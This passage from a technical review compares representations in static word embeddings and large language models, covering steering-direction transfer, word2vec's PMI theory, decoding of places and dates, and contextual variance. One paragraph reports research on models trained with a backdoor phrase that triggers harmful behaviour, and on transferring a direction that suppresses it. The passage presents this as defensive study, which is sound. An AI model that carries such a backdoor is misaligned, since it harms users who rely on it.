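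Lampinen and colleagues then put a conversation before the questions. In one conversation, an AI system discusses whether it is conscious. In another, an AI system talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In the model with 27 billion parameters, the total stayed positive for questions about basic science but became negative for questions related to the conversation, meaning that the classifier now labelled the vectors for false answers as true. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8 per cent to zero. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the model's representations adapt to a role it is playing.

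The 12B model showed a somewhat weaker version of the same reversal, but the 4B model showed little reliable change. Two models could therefore represent a question the same way in isolation but differently after a conversation. A similarity score based on isolated sentences would miss this difference.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of size from the 4B model's weaker ability to process context. A model that makes little use of the earlier conversation will not change much in response to it, even if it could represent answers as a larger model does. They also tested only three sizes, all from one family, so the results can't distinguish a gradual increase from a threshold somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

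### Carrying steering directions from small models to large ones

Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour by adding a vector, called a steering direction, to its representations while it runs. If a steering direction found in a small model has the same effect in a large one, the two models share something that affects their behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a high similarity score.

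*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of this kind. In the first, Oozeer and colleagues worked with models with a "backdoor", meaning that a particular phrase triggered harmful behaviour. They found a direction that suppressed the behaviour in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then used a small neural network to translate it for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent, within two percentage points of the rate achieved with directions found in the larger models themselves. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, the translated directions usually performed within 5 to 10 per cent of the larger models' own directions.

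The translation between Qwen and Llama is particularly useful evidence because the models come from different developers. But the backdoor was a simple behaviour that researchers had trained into the models, so its transfer shows little about abilities that develop during ordinary training.

In the second study, Lee and colleagues used 100,000 word fragments to find the linear map that best turned one model's fixed vectors into another's. They used this map to translate seven steering directions from Llama-3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The translated directions worked as well as the larger model's own over a range of strengths. They also took a direction that makes GPT-2 Large less toxic and applied it to GPT-2 XL, where it reduced toxicity by the same 20 to 25 per cent.

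The Llama results have the same weakness as the emotion study. Meta made both the 1B and the 3B model by pruning the 8B one, so directions from the small models might work in the large one because the small models inherited them. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem, but GPT-2 XL is only about twice the size of GPT-2 Large. Lee and colleagues also found that the fixed vectors at the start and end of the network have nearly the same arrangement in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, with correlations above 0.9. This range of sizes is much wider, but the comparison leaves out the layers in between, where the model processes context.

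Unlike tests that only read information from a model, steering can show whether that information affects the model's answers. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer a problem correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information it used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. Models can therefore share information that has little effect on their answers.

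### The argument for releasing small versions of large models

Upadhyay and colleagues use these results to argue for a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the large model's parameters. The company would train it on the same data and then train it further to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

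They start from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations grow more alike with scale, and infer that a method that works on a small model's representations should also work on a large model's. But the hypothesis also predicts that the representations of less capable small models differ from those of large ones, so it gives less reason to expect a method to transfer from a small model to a large one than between two large models.

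Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that abilities improve smoothly with size, so the effects of an intervention should be predictable. However, test scores can improve smoothly even if the way a model produces its answers changes. The supporting examples they cite include experiments with toy networks that count against their argument. Small networks in these experiments store several features along the same direction, while larger ones gradually give each feature its own. They call this change a phase transition. If honesty and politeness share a direction in a small model, a researcher who adjusts one will also adjust the other. The same adjustment might have a different effect in a larger model with separate directions.

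The experiments tested smaller differences in size than the proposal would require. The proposal calls for a small model with at most 5 per cent of the large one's parameters, but in the steering experiments the small model always had at least 12.5 per cent, as when a direction was transferred from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless expect directions found in a model with 1 billion parameters to work in one with 70 or even 700 billion. They acknowledge that some behaviours may exist only in frontier models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

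The conversation study gives a reason for caution. Gemma 3 4B has about 15 per cent of the parameters of the 27B model, which makes it larger than an analog would be. A researcher who used it to test a lie detector based on the model's representations might find that the detector remained stable throughout a conversation, but in the 27B model the same kind of detector would start to classify false answers as true. Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction that made the 27B model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no previous conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras. A steering direction that transfers in short tests may therefore fail in longer ones.

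The proposal may still be sound, because it doesn't depend on small and large models becoming similar on their own. A company would train the analog to imitate the large model, which could make the two more alike than if they were trained independently. The similarity between the Llama models suggests that this can work, at least when the small model starts as a pruned copy and has more than a third of the original's parameters. But the more this method contributes to the similarity, the weaker the evidence that independently trained small models resemble large ones.

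### What successful transfer would prove

If a direction from an independently trained small model is translated into a large model by a fitted map and changes the large model's behaviour in the expected way, then the large model has something that corresponds to it. A good test would also translate random directions with the same map, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the large model in general. It would fit the map on material unrelated to the behaviour, since a flexible map trained on examples of the behaviour could supply the direction itself.

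Failure would be harder to interpret. The large model might lack the structure or represent it at a different layer, or the map might be poor. If a linear map failed but a more flexible one succeeded, that would suggest that the structure is present in a different form.

Transfer from small to large has a more basic limitation as a test of continuity, which is that it can't reveal kinds of features that only the large model has. Suppose a small model has 1,000 features that influence its answers, and a large model has the same 1,000 and another 500 of a kind that the small one lacks. Every transfer from small to large would succeed, however important the other 500 were. To find them, researchers would have to start with features of the large model that affect its answers and look for counterparts in the small one without retraining it.

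## How much of the structure was already in static word embeddings?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near one another. One mathematical result shows that its vectors encode the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of words, and another shows that, in an idealised world, the representation on which capable networks converge would also encode PMI. If both results applied to real language models, those models would be approaching something that word2vec was already approximating, which would be a strong argument for continuity.

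### What word2vec computes

The best-known version of word2vec learns by telling real pairs of words from fake ones. A real pair is a word and one of its neighbours in the text, known as its context. For each real pair, the program makes *k* fake ones by combining the word with contexts drawn at random. Every word *w* and every context *c* has its own vector, and the model estimates the probability that a pair is real as

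σ(w · c) = 1/(1 + e^(−w · c))

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which dot products make these estimates most accurate. Suppose a text contains 10,000 pairs, with "ski" as the word in 100 of them and "December" as the context in 200. They would occur together in 100 × 200/10,000 = 2 pairs by chance, but they actually occur together in 20. If *k* is 5, the model is trained on this combination 20 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a fake one. Its best estimate is 20/30, which requires a dot product of log 2, or 0.69. If "August" is also the context in 200 pairs but occurs with "ski" only once, the best estimate is 1/11 and the dot product is log(1/10), or −2.30.

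In general,

w · c = log(#(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

where # stands for the number of pairs and |D| is the total. In the example, the PMI of "ski" is 2.30 with "December" and −0.69 with "August". Subtracting log 5, which is 1.61, gives the two dot products.

So word2vec in effect compresses a table of PMI values into two sets of vectors, one for words and one for contexts. The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to vary independently. With shorter vectors, word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. The equation also relates a word to a context, not to another word. "Ski" and "sledge" should get similar vectors because they need similar dot products with the same contexts, but Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that they do.

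### The same quantity in the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues use similar reasoning about events in the world. They consider a network that receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. As with word2vec, the best judgement depends on how much more often the two occur together than chance predicts. Here, though, both observations pass through the same network *f*, so the dot product directly measures the similarity of their representations:

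f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

A single set of vectors can't reproduce every possible table, because a vector's dot product with itself is never negative. Huh and colleagues prove that a single set can reproduce this table if each event occurs near other instances of itself often enough.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" links observations to reality by assuming that each event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Two pictures, or two descriptions, then occur together exactly as often as the events they represent. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same PMI table and the same similarities.

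They illustrate this with colours. They used small photographs to calculate the PMI of pixel colours that occur within four pixels of each other. They also took the vectors for 20 colour words from two versions of the language model RoBERTa-large. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

### Where the assumptions fail

Language doesn't match events one to one. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "the moon" and "Earth's natural satellite" refer to the same thing. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly holds only when observations match events one to one, although they cite evidence that practical models also learn which things occur together.

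The restriction to pairs matters more for comparing language models with word2vec. Suppose a text mentions four situations equally often: winter in the north in January, summer in the north in July, summer in the south in January, and winter in the south in July. "January" then occurs with "winter" as often as with "summer", and so does "south". The PMI is 0 in each case, so pairwise statistics give no information about how the month and hemisphere together determine the season. To complete "In the south, in January, it is", a model has to combine the two.

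Real text is less balanced. If most of it comes from the Northern Hemisphere, "January" has a positive PMI with "winter", and a model that uses only word-pair statistics will usually get the season right for January, though not for the Southern Hemisphere.

A theory of next-word prediction therefore has to deal with whole contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) analyses a simplified language model that also compresses a table, but each context in this table is the entire preceding text. The compressed table is the sum of two parts. One part reflects how often each word follows each context, much as PMI does. The other reflects only which words follow a context at all, and it comes to dominate as training continues. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), this pattern of which words follow which contexts largely determines how the model arranges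 words and contexts.

This larger table has an entry for "In the south, in January, it is", so it can capture the rule about the seasons. This supports continuity to some extent, since the model is still compressing a record of what occurs together. But the record contains information that no table of word pairs has. Both analyses also assume that the model can give each context whatever vector suits it best. A real transformer has to compute that vector, even for a sentence that has never occurred before, and word2vec has no way to do this.

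### Why static vectors contain calendars and maps

For some concepts, pairs are enough. Karkada and colleagues, who derived the circle of months from co-occurrence, also explain why a simple formula can recover dates and locations from word vectors. If co-occurrence depends only on distance for years and places too, as it does for months, the main directions of variation among the vectors are waves. For a month at position *x* on a calendar that runs from −1 to 1, the components are proportional to

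aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

where *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and σ describes how slowly co-occurrence declines with distance. The first pair of waves is the strongest and produces the circle, while the faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve.

A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear formula can estimate a year or a latitude from the vectors. With *r* components, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*r* for a timeline and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*r*, for a map.

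Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in Wikipedia. Vectors with 1,000 numbers still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The order can be recovered from how often the months occur with other words, because "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" more often with "August". Adding a handful of such seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

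Karkada and colleagues left "May" out of this test because it is also a verb. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, a large language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Their theory is about static vectors, so it doesn't explain how the model does this.

### Places and dates without a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear decoders to predict the coordinates of places, and the years in which historical figures died, from representations in Llama-2. They used the results as evidence that language models contain a model of the world. Barenholtz repeated the experiment with 39,585 places and 37,539 people, but represented each name by the average of the static vectors for its words.

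On names the decoder had not seen, R² for places was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death for Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. So static vectors contain a good deal of this information, but Llama-2 clearly contains more.

Ordinary word associations can reveal roughly where a place is. The vectors of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to those of the names of American universities such as "purdue".

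Averaging word vectors gives two places or people with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, and used the vector for the article about the right place or person. The table compares the median errors for names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
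|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors were statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death. On places, they matched Pythia-2.8B in R², but Pythia's median error was less than half theirs. A few very large errors can lower R² while barely changing the median error.

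The article vectors also had two advantages. Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and both the vectors and the data came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz calls the result an "existence proof" that fixed associations can support most of this decoding once the right place or person is known.

Barenholtz also tested Llama-2-7B's own fixed vectors. The average of the vectors for a name's tokens predicted latitude with an R² of 0.53, longitude with 0.60 and year of death with 0.52, about as well as the older embeddings did. In the later layers, R² rose to 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the older embeddings therefore comes from how its layers process the name rather than from better fixed vectors.

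### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that this advantage comes mostly from coarse sorting of places into countries and people into centuries. About 96 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates is between countries, and over 99 per cent of the variation in year of death is between centuries. Guessing the average position of each place's country would achieve an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's, without distinguishing between places in the same country.

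Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For dates within the same century, Llama-2's correlation was 0.12. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so a richer record of word associations might be enough to sort places by country more accurately, but a map should also put the places within each country in the right order.

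Barenholtz then used a linear map to predict Llama-2's representations from static vectors, and removed the part the map could predict. The decoder's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. So most of the information the decoder used is also in static vectors.

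In another test, Barenholtz removed everything that identified a place's country from Llama-2's representations and trained a new decoder on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first decoder had probably learned mainly to tell countries apart, since that reduces its errors the most, and so made little use of finer detail. Removing the remaining static structure as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's representations therefore contain considerable information about positions within countries, and a linear map from static vectors accounts for only part of it.

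Barenholtz trained decoders on four continents and tested them on a fifth, where a decoder that had found a map might be expected to still work. With every representation, the decoders did worse than guessing the average position. When Barenholtz held out whole historical periods instead, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the static vectors tested. This is weak evidence that the language models have a more general timeline than the static vectors do.

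### Pain and emotion

Researchers have also used decoding to argue that language models represent pain and emotion. Tagliabue and colleagues studied 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that separated sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", from similar sentences about fear, sadness or neutral events. Barenholtz repeated the test with averaged static word vectors.

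Static vectors had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and the language models had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Counting keywords gave an AUC of only 0.73, so ruling out keywords doesn't rule out word associations as an explanation. The language models' advantage was clearer for sentences about intense positive experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues report that every language model separated these from pain, but the static vectors had an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71.

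Sofroniew and colleagues had studied emotions using stories about characters who feel a certain emotion. They told the writer never to name the emotion, so that a decoder couldn't succeed just by detecting the word. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that a smaller model wrote to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions.

Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. A story about grief contains many words that are common in other stories about grief, even if it never uses the word "grief". Static vectors for the emotion words alone, without any training stories, identified the right emotion in 28 to 33 per cent.

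The ban on naming emotions is therefore not an adequate control. Barenholtz had no results on the same stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Sofroniew and colleagues studied, so we can't tell from this how that model compares with static vectors. Both original studies also found that the directions affected what the models did, which can't be tested with a static embedding.

### Which words are alike?

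A static embedding and a language model could contain the same facts about places and still differ in which words they represent as similar. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models, including word2vec and GloVe, which an earlier study by Freestone and Karmaker Santu had left out. The largest models whose size is stated have 8 billion parameters.

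One test used analogies. If the vectors capture the relation between "walk" and "walked", then subtracting "walk" from "walked" and adding "talk" should give a vector close to "talked". OpenAI's ADA-002 gave the right word in 41 per cent of cases and Google's PaLM2 embedding model in 40 per cent. The static embeddings GloVe and word2vec scored 35 and 32 per cent, while LLaMA2-7B scored 14 per cent and the other open-weight large models about 5 per cent or less.

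These results do not show that most large models encode less about words than GloVe does. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model single words and took the vectors from its final layer. An ordinary language model uses that layer to predict the next word, whereas ADA-002 and the PaLM2 model are designed to produce embeddings. The test also favours models that encode word forms. In Freestone and Karmaker Santu's results, ADA-002 scored 76 per cent on inflections, such as plurals, and only 12 per cent on encyclopaedic relations, such as countries and their capitals.

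Mahajan and colleagues also correlated the models' similarity scores for billions of word pairs, but they excluded word2vec and GloVe because their vocabularies were too different. Their study lacks the comparison that would best answer the question. However, Hu and colleagues found low CKA between language models and static embeddings, which suggests that their geometries differ.

Some of the difference may already be present in the fixed word vectors at a language model's input. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, compared Pythia 12B's vectors with human ratings of word similarity and relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but not similar. Pythia's vectors had a correlation of 0.56 with similarity ratings and 0.21 with relatedness ratings, compared with 0.59 and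 0.50 for GloVe. Pythia's vectors distinguish the two relations more sharply because they reflect relatedness less, not because they reflect similarity better.

### A large language model against fastText

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with the largest model, LLaMA3-70B. The researchers gave the model some examples of descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a description on its own, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". They then compared the model's representation just before it named the object with static vectors for the object's name.

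| Test | fastText | One vector per word sense | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.464 | 0.513 | 0.776 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Assigning objects to categories | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

The middle column shows results for DeConf, a set of static vectors with separate entries for each sense of a word. DeConf closed about 70 per cent of the gap between fastText and LLaMA3-70B in the odd-one-out test and 57 per cent in the category test. As with Barenholtz's article vectors, much of the language model's advantage seems to come from representing the intended sense of a word. But DeConf closed only 16 per cent of the gap in similarity ratings, so this doesn't explain the whole advantage.

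Xu and colleagues also used the representations to predict activity in the brains of people looking at pictures of the objects. They fitted models with the fastText vectors alone, the LLaMA3-70B vectors alone, and both together. The variance unique to fastText is the extra variance explained when its vectors are added to those from LLaMA3-70B. Suppose LLaMA3-70B explains 30 per cent of the variance in some part of the brain, fastText explains 18 per cent, and the two together explain 31 per cent. Then 1 per cent is unique to fastText, 13 per cent is unique to LLaMA3-70B, and they share 17 per cent.

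fastText added little beyond LLaMA3-70B, while LLaMA3-70B added considerably more beyond fastText across the visual system. We would expect this if the large model had kept the useful structure of static embeddings and extended it, but the result doesn't show what kind of structure was added.

The comparison also gave LLaMA3-70B a description of each object but gave fastText only the object's name. A description of a fire engine might mention that it is red and has wheels. Averaging the fastText vectors for all the words in each description, as Barenholtz did with sentences about pain, would show how much of the extra variance comes from the descriptions.

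### When a model's fixed vectors take shape

Papadimitriou and Prince also followed the fixed vectors of two language models through training, using 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They used RSA to compare distances between the vectors with human similarity ratings, GloVe distances and grammatical categories.

The match with meaning developed early in training. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of human ratings came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 steps. Matches with grammatical categories generally peaked at about 15 per cent of training and then declined slightly. The results for OLMo were similar, except that its match with parts of speech kept rising.

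The vectors kept moving after this point. Frequent words settled first, while rarer words still had traces of their random starting positions at the end. Most of the word pairs that moved closest together late in training were rare technical nouns and their plurals.

The early match fits Karkada and colleagues' suggestion that language models first learn simple co-occurrence statistics and then build on them. But the order of learning is weak evidence about what the model learns later, which could build on those statistics and still include structure they don't contain. Papadimitriou and Prince examined only the model's vocabulary vectors, so their results would not show any new structure in the layers that combine words.

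### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

Barenholtz's results suggest that a successful decoder doesn't show that a language model has a new kind of structure. If static vectors allow the same decoding, the result could come from word associations. To argue that the structure is new, researchers need to show that the language model does better than static vectors and that its advantage reflects a difference in kind.

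The claim that language models contain nothing new is much stronger. To support it, researchers would have to show that word associations explain the rest of the model's advantage, including the order of places within countries, which Barenholtz's linear map could not account for. They would also have to explain how the model uses the information, since a decoder might find the right country from either a map or a list of cities sorted by country, but only the map would help someone plan a route.

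Barenholtz does not make the stronger claim, and recommends tests in which word associations conflict with the facts. For example, a passage could place a person with a typically Roman name in twentieth-century Canada. An average of static vectors would mix the associations of the name with those of the setting. If a language model's representation matched the right century and country in many such passages, word associations alone would be a less plausible explanation.

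Other tests could vary the facts while hardly changing the words. Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios in which only a quantity changed, and Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors aren't a useful comparison for those scenarios. Larger models also need testing, because many of the strongest claims concern models much larger than Llama-2-7B.

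## What does context add that a fixed word vector cannot hold?

An average of static word vectors is the same for "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", and longer vectors or more training text wouldn't change that. Static vectors can still hold a good deal of information about places, dates and feelings, because for these it often matters only which words appear together.

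Laying the word vectors end to end instead would give the two sentences different representations. But word order alone doesn't show who advised whom, because "The doctor was advised by the president" describes the same event as "The president advised the doctor" with the two people in the opposite order. "Doctor" has the same vector whether the doctor gives or gets advice, so working out who gave it takes a rule of grammar that the word vectors don't contain.

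A contextual model can give "doctor" a different vector in each sentence. Researchers have measured how much these vectors vary, what they vary with, and whether they vary in the same way across models.

### How much of a word one vector captures

The best-known early measurements come from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). The study covers ELMo, a contextual model from 2018 that reads text one word at a time, and the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, which have a little over 100 million parameters each. For each word, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. This average is 1 for a static embedding. In all three models, it was lower in the upper layers than in the lower ones, so vectors in the upper layers depended more on context.

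Raw cosines can mislead because the vectors of a contextual model tend to point in similar directions. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words. Newer models need the same correction, since *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports this tendency in Llama as well as BERT. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) reports that the tendency is stronger when the preceding text is harder to compress, so a baseline from one kind of text may not suit another.

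Ethayarajh's most quoted result is that, after correction, a static vector could explain less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, in every layer of every model. The measure is the share of variance along the single best direction,

σ₁²/Σσᵢ²

where the σ's are the strengths of the directions along which the word's vectors vary. Ethayarajh concludes that even the best static vector would be a poor replacement for the contextual ones.

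The figure seems to describe how a word's vectors scatter around their average, so it would not show how much the average itself captures. If a set of vectors have equal lengths, the best single direction must account for a share of their total squared length at least as large as their average cosine. In GPT-2 that share would be at least 60 per cent, yet the uncorrected figure was only about 30 per cent. The calculation therefore seems to have removed each word's average vector first, as this kind of analysis usually does.

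The average vector's share of the squared length can differ greatly from the best single direction's share of the scatter around that average. Suppose a word appears in 40 contexts. Its vector always has a 10 in the first position and a 1 or a −1 in one of 20 other positions, with each combination of position and sign occurring once. The average vector accounts for 100/101 of the squared length, or 99 per cent. But the scatter is spread evenly over 20 directions, so no single direction accounts for more than 5 per cent of it.

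Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured the average vector's contribution directly. For any word,

average squared length = squared length of the average vector + variance around it

In the sixth layer of BERT-base, the average vector for "winked" accounted for 404.5 of the total of 485.6, or 83 per cent. For "once", the figure was 49 per cent. Both percentages include whatever all words have in common, so they overstate what is specific to each word. Across six models with up to 355 million parameters, the share of the variance within words rather than between them grew in the deeper layers. A fixed vector for each word therefore captures less of the differences among vectors in deeper layers, but still far more than the 5 per cent figure suggests.

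Ethayarajh also found that a contextual model contains good static vectors. The main direction of each word's vectors in BERT's first layer, used as a static embedding, outperformed GloVe on seven of nine standard tests. On one test of word similarity, it scored 0.315 and GloVe scored 0.194. This fits the continuity view, since the contextual model seems to have kept what the older embeddings had and improved on it.

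The variation around the average reflects more than differences between dictionary senses. Function words such as "of" and "to" were among the most variable, although they don't have several distinct meanings the way "bank" does. Giving each sense its own fixed vector, as DeConf does, would therefore still miss much of the variation.

### Sensitivity to earlier sentences

Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, used RSA to compare a model with itself as the context changed. They gave each model the words of a chapter from a Harry Potter book, first with no context, then with the earlier words of the same sentence, then with more and more of the preceding sentences. If the words keep the same arrangement as the context grows, the RSA score stays at 1, as it always would for GloVe.

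In ELMo and another recurrent model, the arrangement stopped changing after about three sentences, but in BERT it kept changing at a roughly constant rate with each added sentence. Abnar and colleagues attribute the continued change to self-attention, which connects every word directly to every other, however far apart they are.

Some of BERT's sensitivity may come from a word's position rather than from the content of its context. Grindrod and Grindrod explain that a transformer adds a position vector to each word's fixed vector before self-attention begins. Putting more sentences in front of a word moves it to a later position, which would change its representation even if the content of those sentences had no effect. That might help explain why BERT's first layer was more sensitive than its last. The study therefore shows that contextual models differ in how far back their context reaches,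 but it doesn't show what they take from that context.

### How context moves a word

Hu and colleagues asked whether context moves words in the same way in different models. Their 23 models come from six families and have had no training to follow instructions. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:", followed by a word. Five other prompts asked for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of word *w* by prompt *τ* is the difference between its vectors,

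φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral)

A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every context, so every displacement is zero. The measure therefore captures only the effect of context.

Hu and colleagues found that a prompt moves different words in different directions, so one extra vector per prompt can't describe its whole effect. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in the directions of movement. But the movements were still related. The squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, measured in radians, averaged 0.43 to 0.75. This corresponds to about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas random directions would be about 90 degrees away. At those angles, between 41 and 62 per cent of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction, so roughly half of what a prompt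 does is the same for every word.

The other half is partly systematic. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32, so a property of the static embedding partly predicts how context affects a word in a large language model. This link is weak, since even a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in rank.

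Words that moved similarly in one model also tended to do so in others. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving the most weight to words that moved most like it in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, these predictions were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights. A useful next test would be to take the weights from word2vec instead. If those predictions were nearly as good, the effect of context could largely be derived from the static embedding, whereas failure would suggest that the static embedding lacks the shared pattern.

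In another test, Hu and colleagues took 40 words, each in 100 Wikipedia passages, recorded which passages gave a word similar vectors, and compared the results between models. CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most of the model pairs they show. Word2vec can't be compared this way because it gives a word the same vector in all 100 passages. But an average of the surrounding words' static vectors could be, and it would also separate a passage about human nature from one about nature reserves. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show that the similarity between models reflects anything beyond the topic of the passage.

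### Controls with static vectors and scrambled prompts

Hu and colleagues compared language models with word2vec and GloVe to test whether the agreement between language models comes from simple word statistics. As a further control, they gave the language models scrambled prompts, made by pooling the words of all six templates and redistributing them at random. They measured agreement with debiased CKA.

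At every layer, agreement under real prompts was higher than both agreement under scrambled prompts and agreement with the static embeddings. The gap between real and scrambled prompts widened with depth. The reported effect size, a rank-biserial correlation above 0.82, means that a random score from the real prompts would exceed a random control score more than 91 per cent of the time. Agreement with the static embeddings was highest for words with many close neighbours in word2vec.

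Hu and colleagues conclude that models share more than "distributional habit". The scrambled prompts support this because they keep the words of the real prompts but destroy the meaning. The comparison with word2vec and GloVe is less decisive. Those embeddings differ from language models in training text, method and lack of context, and any of these differences could lower the score. The embeddings also record only which words occur near one another. A model could learn richer statistics about whole phrases, but those would still be statistics about language.

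A model's MMLU score predicted how closely its movements resembled those in Qwen2.5-32B better than its parameter count did. Judging by the *p*-value for parameter count (0.236 with CKA), the correlation covers 16 models, the number with an MMLU score when Qwen2.5-32B is excluded.

Larger models in this group aren't always more capable, because the models differ so much in age and training. Llama-2 13B scores 54.8 on MMLU and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. Ministral 3B scores 70.7 with less than a quarter of the parameters, but its developer made it by pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. Five of the 16 models also belong to the same family as the reference model. The correlations are therefore good evidence that parameter count alone doesn't determine how context changes a word's vector, but weaker evidence about what does.

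### Changing one model's sentences

Wu and Khosla tested 16 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to find which properties of a sentence the agreement between models depends on. In one model, they measured the distance between sentences *i* and *j*. In the other, they measured the distance between sentence *i* and an altered version of sentence *j*. They correlated the two sets of distances over all pairs of different sentences. If the alteration doesn't change the second model's representations, the correlation equals the ordinary RSA score.

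An average of static word vectors is a natural baseline, but Wu and Khosla did not include one. The last column of the table shows whether each alteration would change such an average.

| Alteration to one model's sentences | RSA, intact | RSA, altered | Would a static average change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 | Yes |
| All words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 | No |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 | Yes |
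| Logical scope | 0.43 | 0.18 | Yes |

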